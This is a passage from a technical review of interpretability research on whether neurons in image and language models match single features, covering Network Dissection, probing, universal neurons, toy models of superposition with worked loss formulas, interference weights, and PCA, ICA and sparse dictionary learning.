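Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, searched for better axes without using labels. They reasoned that an image patch showing a car does not also show a plane or the sky, so with good axes only a few directions should exceed their thresholds at any one position. They trained a rotation of the neuron axes and a set of thresholds to meet this condition. They also penalised directions that were almost never active,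 since a direction that is never active meets the condition trivially.

They scored the results with a version of Network Dissection, using two totals. One is equivalent to the sum of all the directions' scores, and the other is the number of distinct concepts, averaged over every possible cut-off. In the last layer of a ResNet18 trained on places, the learned axes beat the neurons on both totals. In a VGG16 trained on objects, they had a higher sum but about the same number of concepts. Without the penalty on inactive directions, the learned axes' sum was well below the neurons' in both networks.

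The comparison gave the learned axes an advantage because their thresholds came from training, while the neurons kept Bau's 0.5 percent rule, which limits scores for common concepts. Some of the gain may therefore come from better thresholds instead of better directions. A learned rotation can probably beat the neurons in some networks, but Doumanoglou and colleagues don't isolate how much of the improvement comes from the rotation.

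### The first 1,056 neurons of InceptionV1

Network Dissection can only describe a neuron with a concept from its list. "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" sorted all 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers into families without such a list, using optimised images, photographs and the weights to and from neighbouring layers.

Most of the first layer consists of Gabor filters and detectors of colour contrast. In the third layer, about a quarter of the neurons detect lines, and others detect corners, tiny curves and textures. Mixed3a has detectors for triangles, small circles and the absence of colour. Nearly all the large weights into one of the neurons that detect the absence of colour are negative and come from colour detectors, so any colour lowers its value. Mixed3b has neurons that combine several cues to find the boundary between two objects, and neurons that detect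 fur parting in a particular direction, probably because so many of the training categories are dogs.

Mixed3b also has many neurons that are hard to describe. They respond to things too complex to be simple shapes or textures, but they are not yet specific to any object. Some seemed to be partial detectors for an animal's body part that also responded to many other things.

The survey does not give the share of neurons that match a single feature, and estimating it from the survey would be risky because the researchers spent months on a few neurons and only minutes on many others. They also regard some of the families as categories of convenience. A neuron with a simple label can also respond to a mixture of features. For example, Gorton later split a double-curve neuron mainly into two single-curve directions.

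The researchers compared their families with Network Dissection's labels and found that the labels were often wrong in mixed3b. Many neurons that looked like curve or boundary detectors weakly matched objects that such an early layer is unlikely to detect. One neuron was labelled "cat" but seemed to respond to whiskers pointing left. The method always chooses the best match on its list, and whiskers lie within the region labelled "cat", so a whisker detector can get that label if the list has nothing closer. The low cut-off allows even a poor match to count.

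### Differences between layers and between image networks

Zhou's team asked people to check the automatic labels for neurons in an AlexNet trained on places. Raters wrote a short description of each neuron based on its top image patches, and other raters judged whether the description was valid. If it was, raters then voted on whether it and the automatic label each fitted most of the patches.

| Layer | Neurons with a valid description | Votes for the human description | Votes for the automatic label |
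|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

These figures seem to show that neurons match features better in later layers, whereas the InceptionV1 survey found its tidiest families in early layers. But the raters saw only top-activating patches, so their judgements have the same weakness as Szegedy's. People also agree more readily about objects than about textures. The automatic labels do worst in the first layer, where neurons detect edges, because Broden's colours and textures are a poor substitute for edges.

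The ranking of architectures also depends on whether one counts all the distinct detectors in a layer or divides by its number of neurons. In their last convolutional layers, ResNet-152 had the most distinct detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) and AlexNet. When Zhou's team divided by the number of neurons, VGG came first. Widening AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 neurons produced many more distinct detectors, but going to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) looked at individual neurons and found that neither larger models nor larger datasets made them easier to interpret. These findings are compatible because a wider layer can cover more concepts even if its average neuron is no clearer.

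Networks with the same architecture had different numbers and kinds of detectors depending on how they were trained. AlexNets trained on places had more detectors than those trained on objects, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects. Networks that learned from tasks without human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from images, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour in black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, since its inputs contained no colour. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values during training, substantially reduced the number of detectors without reducing accuracy. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the axes rotate more easily during training, but did not test this.

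### Probing for single neurons in language models

For language models, researchers can label tokens instead of pixels, which are what Broden labels. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use at most k MLP neurons. With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron's value, so a high score means that this neuron alone separates tokens with the feature from the other tokens in the test. They tried over 100 features in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

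One test used 21 compound words such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. The researchers found many early-layer neurons that fired on a compound but not when either word was paired with a different one, which made them almost perfect detectors by the standard of this test. But on a much wider range of text, these neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The model could still recognise "social security" because three neurons responded to it and otherwise responded to mostly different phrases, so the sum of their activations separated it almost perfectly from everything else.

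The middle layers had much better candidates for monosemantic neurons. One fired on French text, and another fired on the word "return" only in Go code. In the 70-million-parameter model, setting the French neuron to zero raised the loss on French by 8 percent and hardly affected other languages. In the largest model, with about 524,000 neurons, removing one French neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2 percent. A neuron can therefore detect French very well even if the model barely depends on it.

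Even these neurons did not match their features exactly. The French neuron also fired on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons did not fire on comments in code. Gurnee and colleagues think the neurons are probably monosemantic but say this is extremely difficult to prove, because a very rare second feature would not appear in a random sample.

The choice of test examples can also inflate a neuron's score. Suppose a neuron fires on 95 percent of the tokens in titles and 1 percent of other tokens. If half the test tokens come from titles, 99 percent of the neuron's firings are on titles. In ordinary text where one token in 1,000 comes from a title, only about 9 percent are. Gurnee's team found a real example, a neuron that scored above 0.95 out of 1 for detecting the titles of scientific papers, although paper titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest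 came from section titles, so the neuron probably did match a feature, but a broader one than the researchers had labelled.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

Probing finds only features that someone has thought to label. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) avoided labels in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* by looking for neurons that reappear when the same model is trained from different random starting weights. An arbitrary mixture of features is unlikely to appear twice, so a neuron that reappears is a good candidate for matching a feature.

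"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" measures how neurons correlate across five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one model, it finds the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others, then subtracts the highest correlation found after randomly rotating the other model's axes. The average difference is the neuron's excess correlation, and the paper calls a neuron universal if this is above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons were universal, or about 1.3 percent. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and was 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small.

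Most of these neurons had clear interpretations. The most common kind fired on a single word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron fired most strongly on the letter itself and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. Others responded to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical property or a topic such as medicine. Before the activation function, universal neurons usually had negative values with occasional large positive ones, as we would expect if each detects something uncommon. The values of non-universal neurons roughly followed a bell curve. Gurnee and colleagues took the small number of universal neurons as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

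Recurrence is only a rough substitute for matching a feature. A neuron could match a feature in one copy while a second copy spreads that feature over several neurons. Two neurons could also both respond to a common feature but to different rare ones.

The count depends heavily on the cut-off, and the researchers say there is no principled way to choose one. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurement on GPT-2 small with 5 million tokens. Late in training, 11.3 percent of neurons were universal at a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7 percent at 0.5, and 2.4 percent at 0.6. The paper also reports that setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions far more than setting non-universal ones to zero. It is unclear how far to trust this result, because the paper describes the comparison group both as controls and as all the other neurons. All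 the other neurons would be about 94 percent of the total, and it would be very surprising if setting that many to zero had the smaller effect.

### Counts from newer models

These counts, and Bills and colleagues' finding that very few of GPT-2 XL's neurons had high-scoring automatic descriptions, come from small models that are now several years old. More recent work covers larger models but often counts neurons for only one kind of feature. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) estimates that neurons tied to a single language make up roughly 0.3 percent of the total, with about as many shared between languages. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that neurons that distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word made up under 2 percent of the neurons in every layer tested. Both figures leave out neurons that match other kinds of feature,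 such as medical text, so they don't measure how many neurons match a feature of any kind.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead measured how many neurons a particular behaviour needs. Their main test was whether Llama 3.1 8B gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after a phrase like "The parents". They ranked neurons by estimated influence, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values. Keeping about 200 of the model's hundreds of thousands of neurons preserved the behaviour almost completely.

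They also tried the axes of the MLP outputs, which have no privileged basis. With the same ranking method for both, they needed about 100 times as many output axes as neurons. This is some of the best evidence that neurons are better than arbitrary axes in a modern language model, although MLP outputs and activations differ in more than their choice of axes. The test covered only one grammatical task, so it does not show that each of the 200 neurons has only one function.

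A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, using a few active directions at a time. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured how much of a transcoder's activity came from directions that closely matched a single neuron, both in what they detect and in what they write to the output. In Gemma 3 4B, the share was almost none in the early layers and over half from the middle of the model onwards. In the late layers of the Gemma models, it rose from 58 percent at 1 billion parameters to 83 percent at 27 billion.

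This agrees with the probing results from 2023, in which early neurons mixed many phrases and the clearest single-feature neurons were in the middle layers. Early layers still have some clear neurons, since many of the universal neurons for single words were in GPT-2's first two layers. Image networks seem to differ, with their first layers among the easiest to describe. This is probably because a few dozen edge and colour detectors can capture much of an image, whereas a language model's early layers have to recognise an enormous number of words and phrases.

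### How much the measure decides

Shabalin and Piotrowski also applied different measures to the same models and got very different results. They looked for neurons that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. By the usual probing score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the best single neuron for each phrase averaged 0.988. They then looked at the text that activated each of these neurons most strongly. It contained the right phrase in almost no cases, compared with 76 percent for the transcoder's directions. A neuron can respond more strongly to a phrase than to nearly all other text and still respond most strongly to something else. In a newer Gemma model that has many more neurons and uses only some of them for each token, the text that most strongly activated the neurons contained the right phrase in 20 percent of cases.

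How well neurons match features depends as much on the range of activations tested as on the choice of score. When Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how distinctive each neuron's activating examples were, neurons did about as well as the transcoder's directions on the top examples but noticeably worse on examples from the whole range. They also counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate features, because activations in these models can have either sign. Requiring both signs to have the same meaning would produce fewer matches.

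In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 78 percent of neurons had a closely matching direction in a transcoder with about 32,000 directions, and 93 percent had one in a transcoder with about 256,000. But the matching direction typically fired only about a third as often as its neuron, so it accounted for only some of the times the neuron was active.

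## Why do features stop lining up with neurons?

Nobody has a complete list of the features that a real network represents, so it is hard to find out why one of its neurons responds to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training toy networks on made-up data whose features they chose themselves, which let them see which features a network stored and in which directions. They explain these mixed neurons by superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions and so can't give each feature its own neuron.

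### The toy model

The input to the simplest toy network is a list x of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the feature's sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The arithmetic is easier with p = 1 − S, the chance that a feature is active. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to get a shorter list h of m numbers, then tries to rebuild the input from h:

h = Wx

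x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction. Multiplying by Wᵀ projects h back onto these directions, and b adds a constant to each result. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i costs. Importance stands for how useful a feature is to the task. For a network that sorts dog breeds, floppy ears would have a high importance.

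In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the network 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network used one dimension for each of the five most important features and did not represent the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, often as pairs pointing in opposite directions. The less important features shared dimensions first, and at high sparsity all the features did. Without the final ReLU, the network stored only the top five at every level of sparsity.

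### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows where the advantage comes from. Take two equally important features, each with importance 1, and a layer with one dimension.

The network could store only the first feature, with W = (1, 0), and always guess the average value p/2 for the second. The first feature then costs nothing. The second costs its variance, which is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

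p/3 − p²/4

Alternatively, the network could store both features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, the larger value comes out too low by the amount of the smaller one, and the smaller comes out as zero, so both errors equal the smaller value. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability p². The total cost is therefore

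2 × p² × 1/6 = p²/3

Sharing gives a lower loss than dropping a feature when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which means p < 4/7. At p = 0.05, the loss is about 0.0160 from dropping a feature and about 0.0008 from sharing. The ratio between the two grows as features get rarer, because the loss from dropping a feature shrinks roughly in proportion to p, while the loss from sharing shrinks with p².

The ReLU is essential. When only the second feature is active, the projection for the first feature is negative, and the ReLU turns it into the correct value, zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* works through a similar case in which features are either on or off. In that case, the best linear reading of h recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The two missing halves add up to one feature's variance, so a linear network does no better than one that drops a feature.

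If one feature is only r times as important as the other, dropping it costs r(p/3 − p²/4) and sharing costs (1 + r)p²/6. Sharing is then cheaper when

p < 4r / (2 + 5r)

With r = 1 this gives 4/7 again. The boundary falls to 0.16 with r = 0.1, and to about 0.02 with r = 0.01. A minor feature has to be much rarer before it is worth storing, because it causes errors in reading a more important feature.

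The exact boundaries depend on the data. For on/off features, sharing is better than dropping a feature when p is below 1/2 if the network outputs zero for the dropped feature, or below 1/3 if it outputs the feature's average value.

### Sharp transitions

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this two-feature case, varying p from 1 to 0.01 and the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 times the first's. They trained ten networks for each combination and discarded the one with the highest loss. The results fell into three regions, where the network stored only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. Comparing the formulas for the three arrangements predicts the same regions, with sharp borders because the best arrangement jumps from (1, 0) to (1, −1) where their losses are equal. Elhage and colleagues call this jump a phase change, by analogy with water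 freezing.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without a bias. In one part of the diagram, the best weights changed smoothly from one arrangement to another instead of switching at a sharp border, which explains a blurred area in the experimental results. McGrath also found an arrangement that the original analysis had missed. When both features are important and often active, the best weights are close to (0.71, 0.71), so the network outputs roughly the average of the two features for both. For equally important features, these weights give a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping one feature with the help of a bias, so the boundary with the opposite-directions arrangement is still 4/7.

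Several other researchers reproduced the main results, including Redwood Research, which also found that the diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions. Redwood's own toy model, in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), gives a more general condition, for features centred on zero. A feature of medium importance gets a fraction of a dimension only if its kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Otherwise, a feature gets a whole dimension or none. For example, suppose a feature is active with probability p, is equally likely to be 1 or −1 when active, and is zero the rest of the time. Its kurtosis is 1/p, so it can share a dimension if it is active less than a third of the time.

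### More features than two

With more dimensions, toy networks arrange features in other shapes, such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. In a pentagon, the directions of five features lie in one plane, 72 or 144 degrees apart. If one feature has the value 1, it adds 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbours and −0.81 to those of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings but leaves the positive ones.

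A negative bias can remove the positive readings too, but it reduces accuracy. If the directions have length 1.2 and the bias is −0.45, the network reads a value of 1 almost exactly and the neighbours as zero, but it reads 0.5 as only 0.27. The trained networks had a slightly negative bias and slightly longer directions, which is a compromise between removing the positive readings and preserving accuracy.

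Elhage and colleagues think the neat shapes may be partly a quirk of their toy model. This seems likely, since most of the shapes come from features that are independent and equally important. When they made some features occur together more often, the network tended to store those at right angles to each other. It tended to store features in opposite directions if they rarely occurred together.

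### Adding neurons

The networks so far have no neurons in the strict sense, because rotating h and adjusting the weights to match changes nothing. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a second ReLU, which acts on the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

They used ten features and five neurons, with each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. They trained 1,000 networks for each level of sparsity because these networks were hard to train, then examined the one with the lowest loss at each level.

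| Chance that a feature is active | Neurons with one feature each | Other neurons | Features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | None | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 neurons share 3 features | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 neurons share 5 features | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 neurons share 6 features | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 neurons share 8 features | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 5 neurons share 10 features | 10 |

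When two neurons share three features, the first neuron fires alone for one feature, the second fires alone for another, and both fire for the third. In the last row of the table, each feature has its own pair of neurons. Five neurons make ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them, so each neuron helps store four features.

The same layer can therefore contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and the features that have their own neurons are the most important ones. This agrees with the two-feature calculation, in which important features tend not to share a neuron unless they are very rare.

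Elhage and colleagues point out a weakness in this toy network. Its task is only to copy the input, and the hidden ReLU interferes with that, so training removes the ReLU's effect whenever possible. For instance, if the hidden layer has a bias, training makes the bias large enough to keep every neuron above zero, where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged.

### A task that needs neurons

The next task was to compute each feature's absolute value, with active features now ranging from −1 to 1. This does require a ReLU, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Without superposition, each feature needs two neurons, and a network with three features and six neurons learned this solution.

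Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for 20 features without sharing neurons. Every neuron represented one feature when features were always active (p = 1), and this was still true at p = 0.3. At p = 0.1, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At p = 0.03, a small number were highly polysemantic and handled features of low importance, and at p = 0.001 every neuron was highly polysemantic. These networks computed something useful with neurons that each mixed several features, so superposition can support computation as well as storage.

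One network did this by sharing a neuron unevenly between two features. In a simplified version, the neuron has an input weight of 2 from feature A and −½ from feature B, with output weights of ½ to A and 2 to B. If A is 1, the neuron's value is 2, which gives the correct output of 1 for A but a false 4 for B. If B is −1, the neuron's value is ½, which gives the correct output of 1 for B and a false output of only ¼ for A. When A is active, a second neuron makes the total for B negative, and the final ReLU turns it into zero.

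It is unclear how often training finds solutions like these. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews a dispute over networks that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features using only 50 neurons. They appeared to do better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. But later experiments traced the advantage to an unintended linear term in the task. Without that term, networks trained on squared error handled half the features and ignored the others. Networks trained on higher powers of the error, which punish large errors more, did compute in superposition, with each neuron serving 10 to 12 features. So whether a network computes in superposition depends on its loss as well as on the sparsity of its features.

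### One strong feature and several weak ones

Many neurons in the absolute-value networks had a large weight from one feature and smaller weights from a few others. This could explain why a neuron in a language model often seems to have a clear meaning until someone looks at its weaker activations.

Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 from its main feature and 0.2 from each of ten others. Each feature is active on 1 percent of inputs, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. We ignore the rare inputs with more than one active feature. Every activation above 0.2 then comes from the main feature. Weaker activations come from the main feature on 0.2 percent of inputs and from the other features on 10 percent, so the other features produce about 98 percent of the weak activations.

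### Why early vision may be easy and language hard

If sparsity causes features to stop lining up with neurons, networks should have more polysemantic neurons where features are rarer. Elhage and colleagues report that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth. This fits, because early layers detect features such as edges and curves, which appear in far more places than the floppy ears detected in later layers. The curve neuron 3b:379 fires in about 11 percent of cases, and at about that feature density, most neurons in the absolute-value task still represented a single feature. The comparison is loose, because a neuron's firing rate differs from a feature's density, and the density at which neurons become polysemantic in the toy task depends on the number of features and their importance.

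Language contains many rare features. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people who are only slightly famous, including some of the paper's authors, whose names probably make up less than one in a million tokens. According to the two-feature formulas, when p is one in a million, sharing causes about a millionth as much error as dropping a feature.

The same reasoning could explain why Gurnee's team found a fairly clean French neuron but only mixed neurons for two-word phrases, since French text is much more common than any one phrase. Early layers may also have to determine a token's meaning, such as whether "die" is English, German, Dutch or Afrikaans, and features for this would be very sparse.

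High-dimensional spaces have room for all these features because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.03, so one active feature barely affects the reading of another. But with 100 features active at once, the interference adds up to a typical false signal of about 0.3, so the features must be sparse even in a very wide layer.

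This account is plausible, but it mostly explains facts that researchers already knew. A stronger test would be to measure how sparse and important a real network's features are, then predict which ones share neurons. Elhage and colleagues left open how to make those measurements.

Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition. These models divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks for each token, so they can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results for two-word phrases fit this prediction, but their mixture-of-experts Gemma model also had many more neurons than the ordinary one, so the comparison doesn't show that the block design itself made the difference.

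### Evidence from trained networks

To prove that a trained network uses superposition, researchers would have to show that it has more features than dimensions and that each feature is readable and in use. No study reviewed in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* shows all of this for a large language model, but several kinds of evidence suggest that superposition occurs in these models.

Probing provides one kind of evidence. The three neurons that together identified "social security" are what we would expect if a feature were spread over shared neurons. But Gurnee's team did not try to show that the model had more features than neurons, and each neuron might also respond to finer features that happen to occur together only in that phrase.

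Another kind of evidence comes from how a model's loss changes with its width. If feature directions are spread roughly at random in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is 1/m, so errors from interference should fall in proportion to 1/m. In open language models, researchers found that the loss fell approximately as 1/m^0.91. To compare this with the theory, they treated each token as a feature and looked only at the final layer, where there are many more tokens than dimensions. The match is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out the middle layers, and other causes could produce a similar exponent.

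Superposition should also make networks easier to fool, because an attacker can slightly activate many features that all interfere with one output in the same direction. In the toy networks, changes of up to a tenth of the input's average length did more than three times as much damage once superposition had formed. In a later experiment with a small classifier, all 1,000 attacks failed when the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. So superposition can make a network vulnerable, but there are other good explanations for adversarial examples, and a network's vulnerability is therefore only weak evidence of superposition.

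### Interference weights

Superposition also affects the weights that connect features. In the first toy model, entry (i, j) of WᵀW is the weight from feature j to output i. The task is to copy each feature, so only the weights from features to their own outputs are useful. The others exist because directions overlap, and *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls them interference weights.

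The basic example has 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2 percent of the time. WᵀW has 10,000 entries, of which 100 are useful and the other 9,900 are interference. If all the directions have length 1, then by a standard bound the squares of the interference weights must add up to at least 400. A typical interference weight is therefore about 0.2 in size, compared with 1 for a useful weight.

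When Olah and colleagues trained a second toy network from a different random seed, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic had seen similar patterns in one-layer transformers, in the weights between sparse autoencoder features and possible next tokens. This similarity is some of the more direct evidence that superposition occurs in real language models, because it concerns a specific side effect and not just the existence of mixed neurons. But the comparison is based on plots that look alike, and the features came from a method that already assumes superposition. Olah and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and ask readers to treat all of them with low confidence.

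Interference weights make a network hard to explain from its weights, even when the features are known. Discarding the small weights would work in the basic example, but in the real model, some features had useful weights no larger than the interference weights. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in size in a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, but only when they stopped training early.

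One way to identify interference weights is to compare each weight with the value it would have in a network without superposition. Another is to remove a weight and check whether the loss rises. Both methods require too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model, where tens of millions of features would have hundreds of trillions of possible connections, but they may be practical for a small sample of weights.

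### Mixed neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to several features even if the layer has room for all of them. The earlier example of two directions turned by 30 degrees shows this, because turning the axes back separates the two features completely.

A ReLU somewhat favors features that line up with neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* suggests that training may still leave features rotated away from the neurons because it may stop at a solution that is good but not the best. This is more likely when features are sparse, since mixing two features does harm only when both are active. A network may also use one neuron for features that usually occur together, according to the same essay.

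Sometimes a task itself calls for mixing. A network can multiply two numbers by using

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

and approximating each square with ReLUs. The essay trained a network with four neurons on this task, and it found roughly this solution. A neuron that computes ReLU(x + y) fires when either number is large, so it looks polysemantic to someone who expects separate neurons for x and y. But there are only two inputs and four neurons, so the layer is not short of room. One could also say that x + y is the real feature and the neuron represents it perfectly.

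Some apparent mixing of features may come from how researchers measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* warns that measures of superposition can fail to distinguish a neuron that mixes unrelated features from one that responds to a single word in several senses. For example, a neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may just be detecting the word.

### Accidents of initialisation

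*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) describes a cause that can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Weights are random before training, so each feature has one neuron that, by chance, responds to it most strongly. If training also favours sparse activations, for instance through a penalty on their size, that neuron tends to become the only one representing the feature. Two unrelated features that start with the same strongest neuron may then both end up represented by it.

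With n features and m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of sharing their strongest neuron, and there are about n²/2 pairs. If both features push the neuron in the same direction, interference forces one of them out. If they push in opposite directions, a ReLU at the output can separate them, as in the two-feature example, so they can stay. This happens about half the time, which gives roughly

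n² / 4m

polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 neurons out of 256, or 4 out of 4,096. Even a layer with 16 times as many neurons as features would have a few.

The simple version of this argument assumes that the two features are never active together, so sharing a neuron doesn't increase the loss. If they are sometimes active together, training pushes them apart, but the push can be very weak. By the earlier formula, sharing adds p²/3 to the loss, or about 0.0000003 when each feature is active once in a thousand inputs. Rare features could therefore stay on the same neuron for a very long time, even if other neurons were free.

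### Telling the causes apart

| | Superposition from lack of room | Rotated features | Accidents of initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features stored | More than the layer has dimensions | No more than the layer has dimensions | Can be fewer than the neurons |
| Can a rotation give every feature its own axis? | No | Yes | No, if two features lie in opposite directions |
| Training again from another random seed | Features that rarely occur together should tend to share again | The mixture may change | Different features should share |
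| Adding neurons | Less sharing, unless the network stores more features | May not help | Less sharing, roughly in proportion to 1/m |

Feature directions can overlap even when a layer has enough neurons for every feature. Two features that end up in opposite directions by accident overlap completely, so they count as superposition under the matrix test of Elhage and colleagues, even though half the layer's neurons may be unused. To tell accidental sharing from a real shortage of neurons, researchers need to count the features or retrain the network from a different starting point. If the new run gives each feature its own neuron without raising the loss, the sharing was accidental.

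Conversely, finding a good rotation doesn't rule out superposition. The rotated axes that Doumanoglou and colleagues found suggest that rotation explains part of the mixing in some image networks. But a layer could contain a few hundred well-separated common features and thousands of rare ones in superposition, and a rotation would recover only the common ones.

A linear probe can detect whether any two input features are both active, even in a suitable random network with no training. Such a network therefore has far more readable properties than neurons, although it hasn't been trained to use any of them. A feature count used as evidence for superposition should include only features whose removal changes what the network does.

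*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* still predicts that superposition accounts for a substantial share. This seems reasonable for language models because they store information about so many rare things.

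## How are feature directions found when the features are not known in advance?

Unsupervised methods look for feature directions using only the activation vectors. Many sets of directions fit the same vectors equally well, so each method needs an extra assumption to choose between them. The methods differ mainly in this assumption.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. It is a good way to plot a high-dimensional space, but a poor way to find features. Jeffrey Elman used it in 1991 to follow the state of a small network as it read a sentence word by word, as Barez and colleagues recount.

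Suppose two independent features have variance 1 and lie 60 degrees apart, at W₁ = (1, 0) and W₂ = (0.5, 0.87). Along a direction u of length 1, the variance is

(u·W₁)² + (u·W₂)²

The variance is highest, at 1.5, along u = (0.87, 0.5), which is halfway between the directions of the two features. PCA returns that direction first, then the one at right angles to it, where the variance is 0.5. The first corresponds to the sum of the two features and the second to their difference, so neither matches a feature.

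PCA finds features reliably only if they are uncorrelated, have directions at right angles and differ in variance. If the two feature directions were at right angles, the variance would be 1 in every direction, so PCA could not distinguish them from any other directions.

Because PCA ranks directions by variance, it also puts rare features last. A feature that is either 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.25 if present in half of inputs, but only about 0.001 if present in one in a thousand. And PCA can't return more directions than the layer has dimensions.

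### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the features vary independently, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. It first stretches the activation space until the variance is 1 in every direction. This puts the directions of independent features at right angles, so only a rotation remains unknown. ICA then looks for the rotation that makes the projections independent of each other.

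In practice, it often looks for projections whose values are as far as possible from a bell curve, because a mixture of independent values is closer to a bell curve than the values themselves. Take two independent features that are each active 5 percent of the time, with positive and negative values equally likely and of the same size. Each has a kurtosis of 20, compared with 3 for a bell curve. A projection at an angle θ to the first feature has a kurtosis of

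3 + 17(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

This value falls from 20 at the first feature to 11.5 at 45 degrees, then rises back to 20 at the second feature. Searching for the peaks finds both directions.

If both features follow bell curves (in statistical terms, if they are Gaussian), there are no peaks. After the stretching, the probability of a pair of values s₁ and s₂ is proportional to

exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the axes leaves that distance unchanged, so the rotated projections are again two independent bell curves. No amount of data could tell us which rotation is the right one. A single Gaussian feature does no harm, because once we know all the other directions, only one is left.

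By a standard theorem, unlimited data determine the feature directions up to order and scale if the features are independent, at most one is Gaussian, there are no more features than dimensions, and no direction is a linear combination of the others. The order is arbitrary, and the scale can't be determined because doubling a direction and halving its feature's values leaves the activations unchanged.

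Sparse features are clearly non-Gaussian, as independent component analysis (ICA) requires. The main obstacle in a language model is the number of features, because ICA computes each one by projection, and a layer with 500 dimensions has only 500 linearly independent projections. ICA's assumption that features are statistically independent is also doubtful, since French text and French names, for example, tend to occur together.

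### Sparse dictionary learning

Sparse dictionary learning drops both requirements and instead assumes that only a few features are active at once. It searches for a large set of directions, called a dictionary, such that each activation vector is a sum of at most k of them.

If at most one feature is active at a time, each activation vector lies along a feature direction, so the directions can be found from the activations even in superposition. If two features can be active at once in a space with more than two dimensions, the activation vectors for each pair lie in a plane. A feature's direction is then the line where the planes of all the pairs that include it meet.

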